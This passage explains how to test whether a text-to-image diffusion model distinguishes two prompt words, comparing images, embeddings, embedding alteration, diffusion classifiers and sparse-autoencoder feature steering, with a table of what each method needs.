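Someone could generate images for both words with the same seeds, look for features that are consistently stronger for "oath", and turn those features up. If the scene became more solemn or public, the denoiser would have a usable distinction between the words that it normally expresses too weakly. If nothing changed, the features might respond to the wording without affecting the picture. Turning up other features by the same amount would show whether any strong disturbance has a similar effect.

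Turning a feature up shows what it can do, which may be more than it does in ordinary use. To learn whether it normally matters, one would turn it off and check whether an existing difference between two prompts gets smaller. Failing to find a relevant feature isn't conclusive either, because the difference may lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce, or in one of the seven blocks that Surkov and colleagues didn't analyse.

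### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing images | Which changes of wording affect what the model usually draws? | Permission to enter prompts |
| Comparing text embeddings | Does the text encoder give the prompts different vectors? | The text encoder |
| Altering the embedding | Which parts of the embedding can the denoiser use or do without? | The text encoder and the denoiser |
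| Drawing intermediate layers | At what stage of encoding can the denoiser draw the concept? | The text encoder and the denoiser |
| Diffusion classifier | Does the denoiser distinguish the prompts on a given picture? | The denoiser and suitable pictures |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which internal features differ, and what do they do to the image? | The denoiser's activations and a large amount of training data |

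Only the images show directly what a model will draw. The internal methods become useful when two prompts that ought to differ produce the same images. It makes sense to check the embeddings first, because if they match exactly, no further tests are needed. If they differ, a classifier is the next easiest test, since it needs no training. Altering the embedding can then show whether the model can draw the missing distinction at all.

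When a commercial service doesn't reveal its model's embeddings or activations, testing an open model is a poor substitute, because models differ too much internally. For example, FLUX.1 still produced accurate images from averaged word vectors, but Stable Diffusion 2.1's images no longer matched the prompt.
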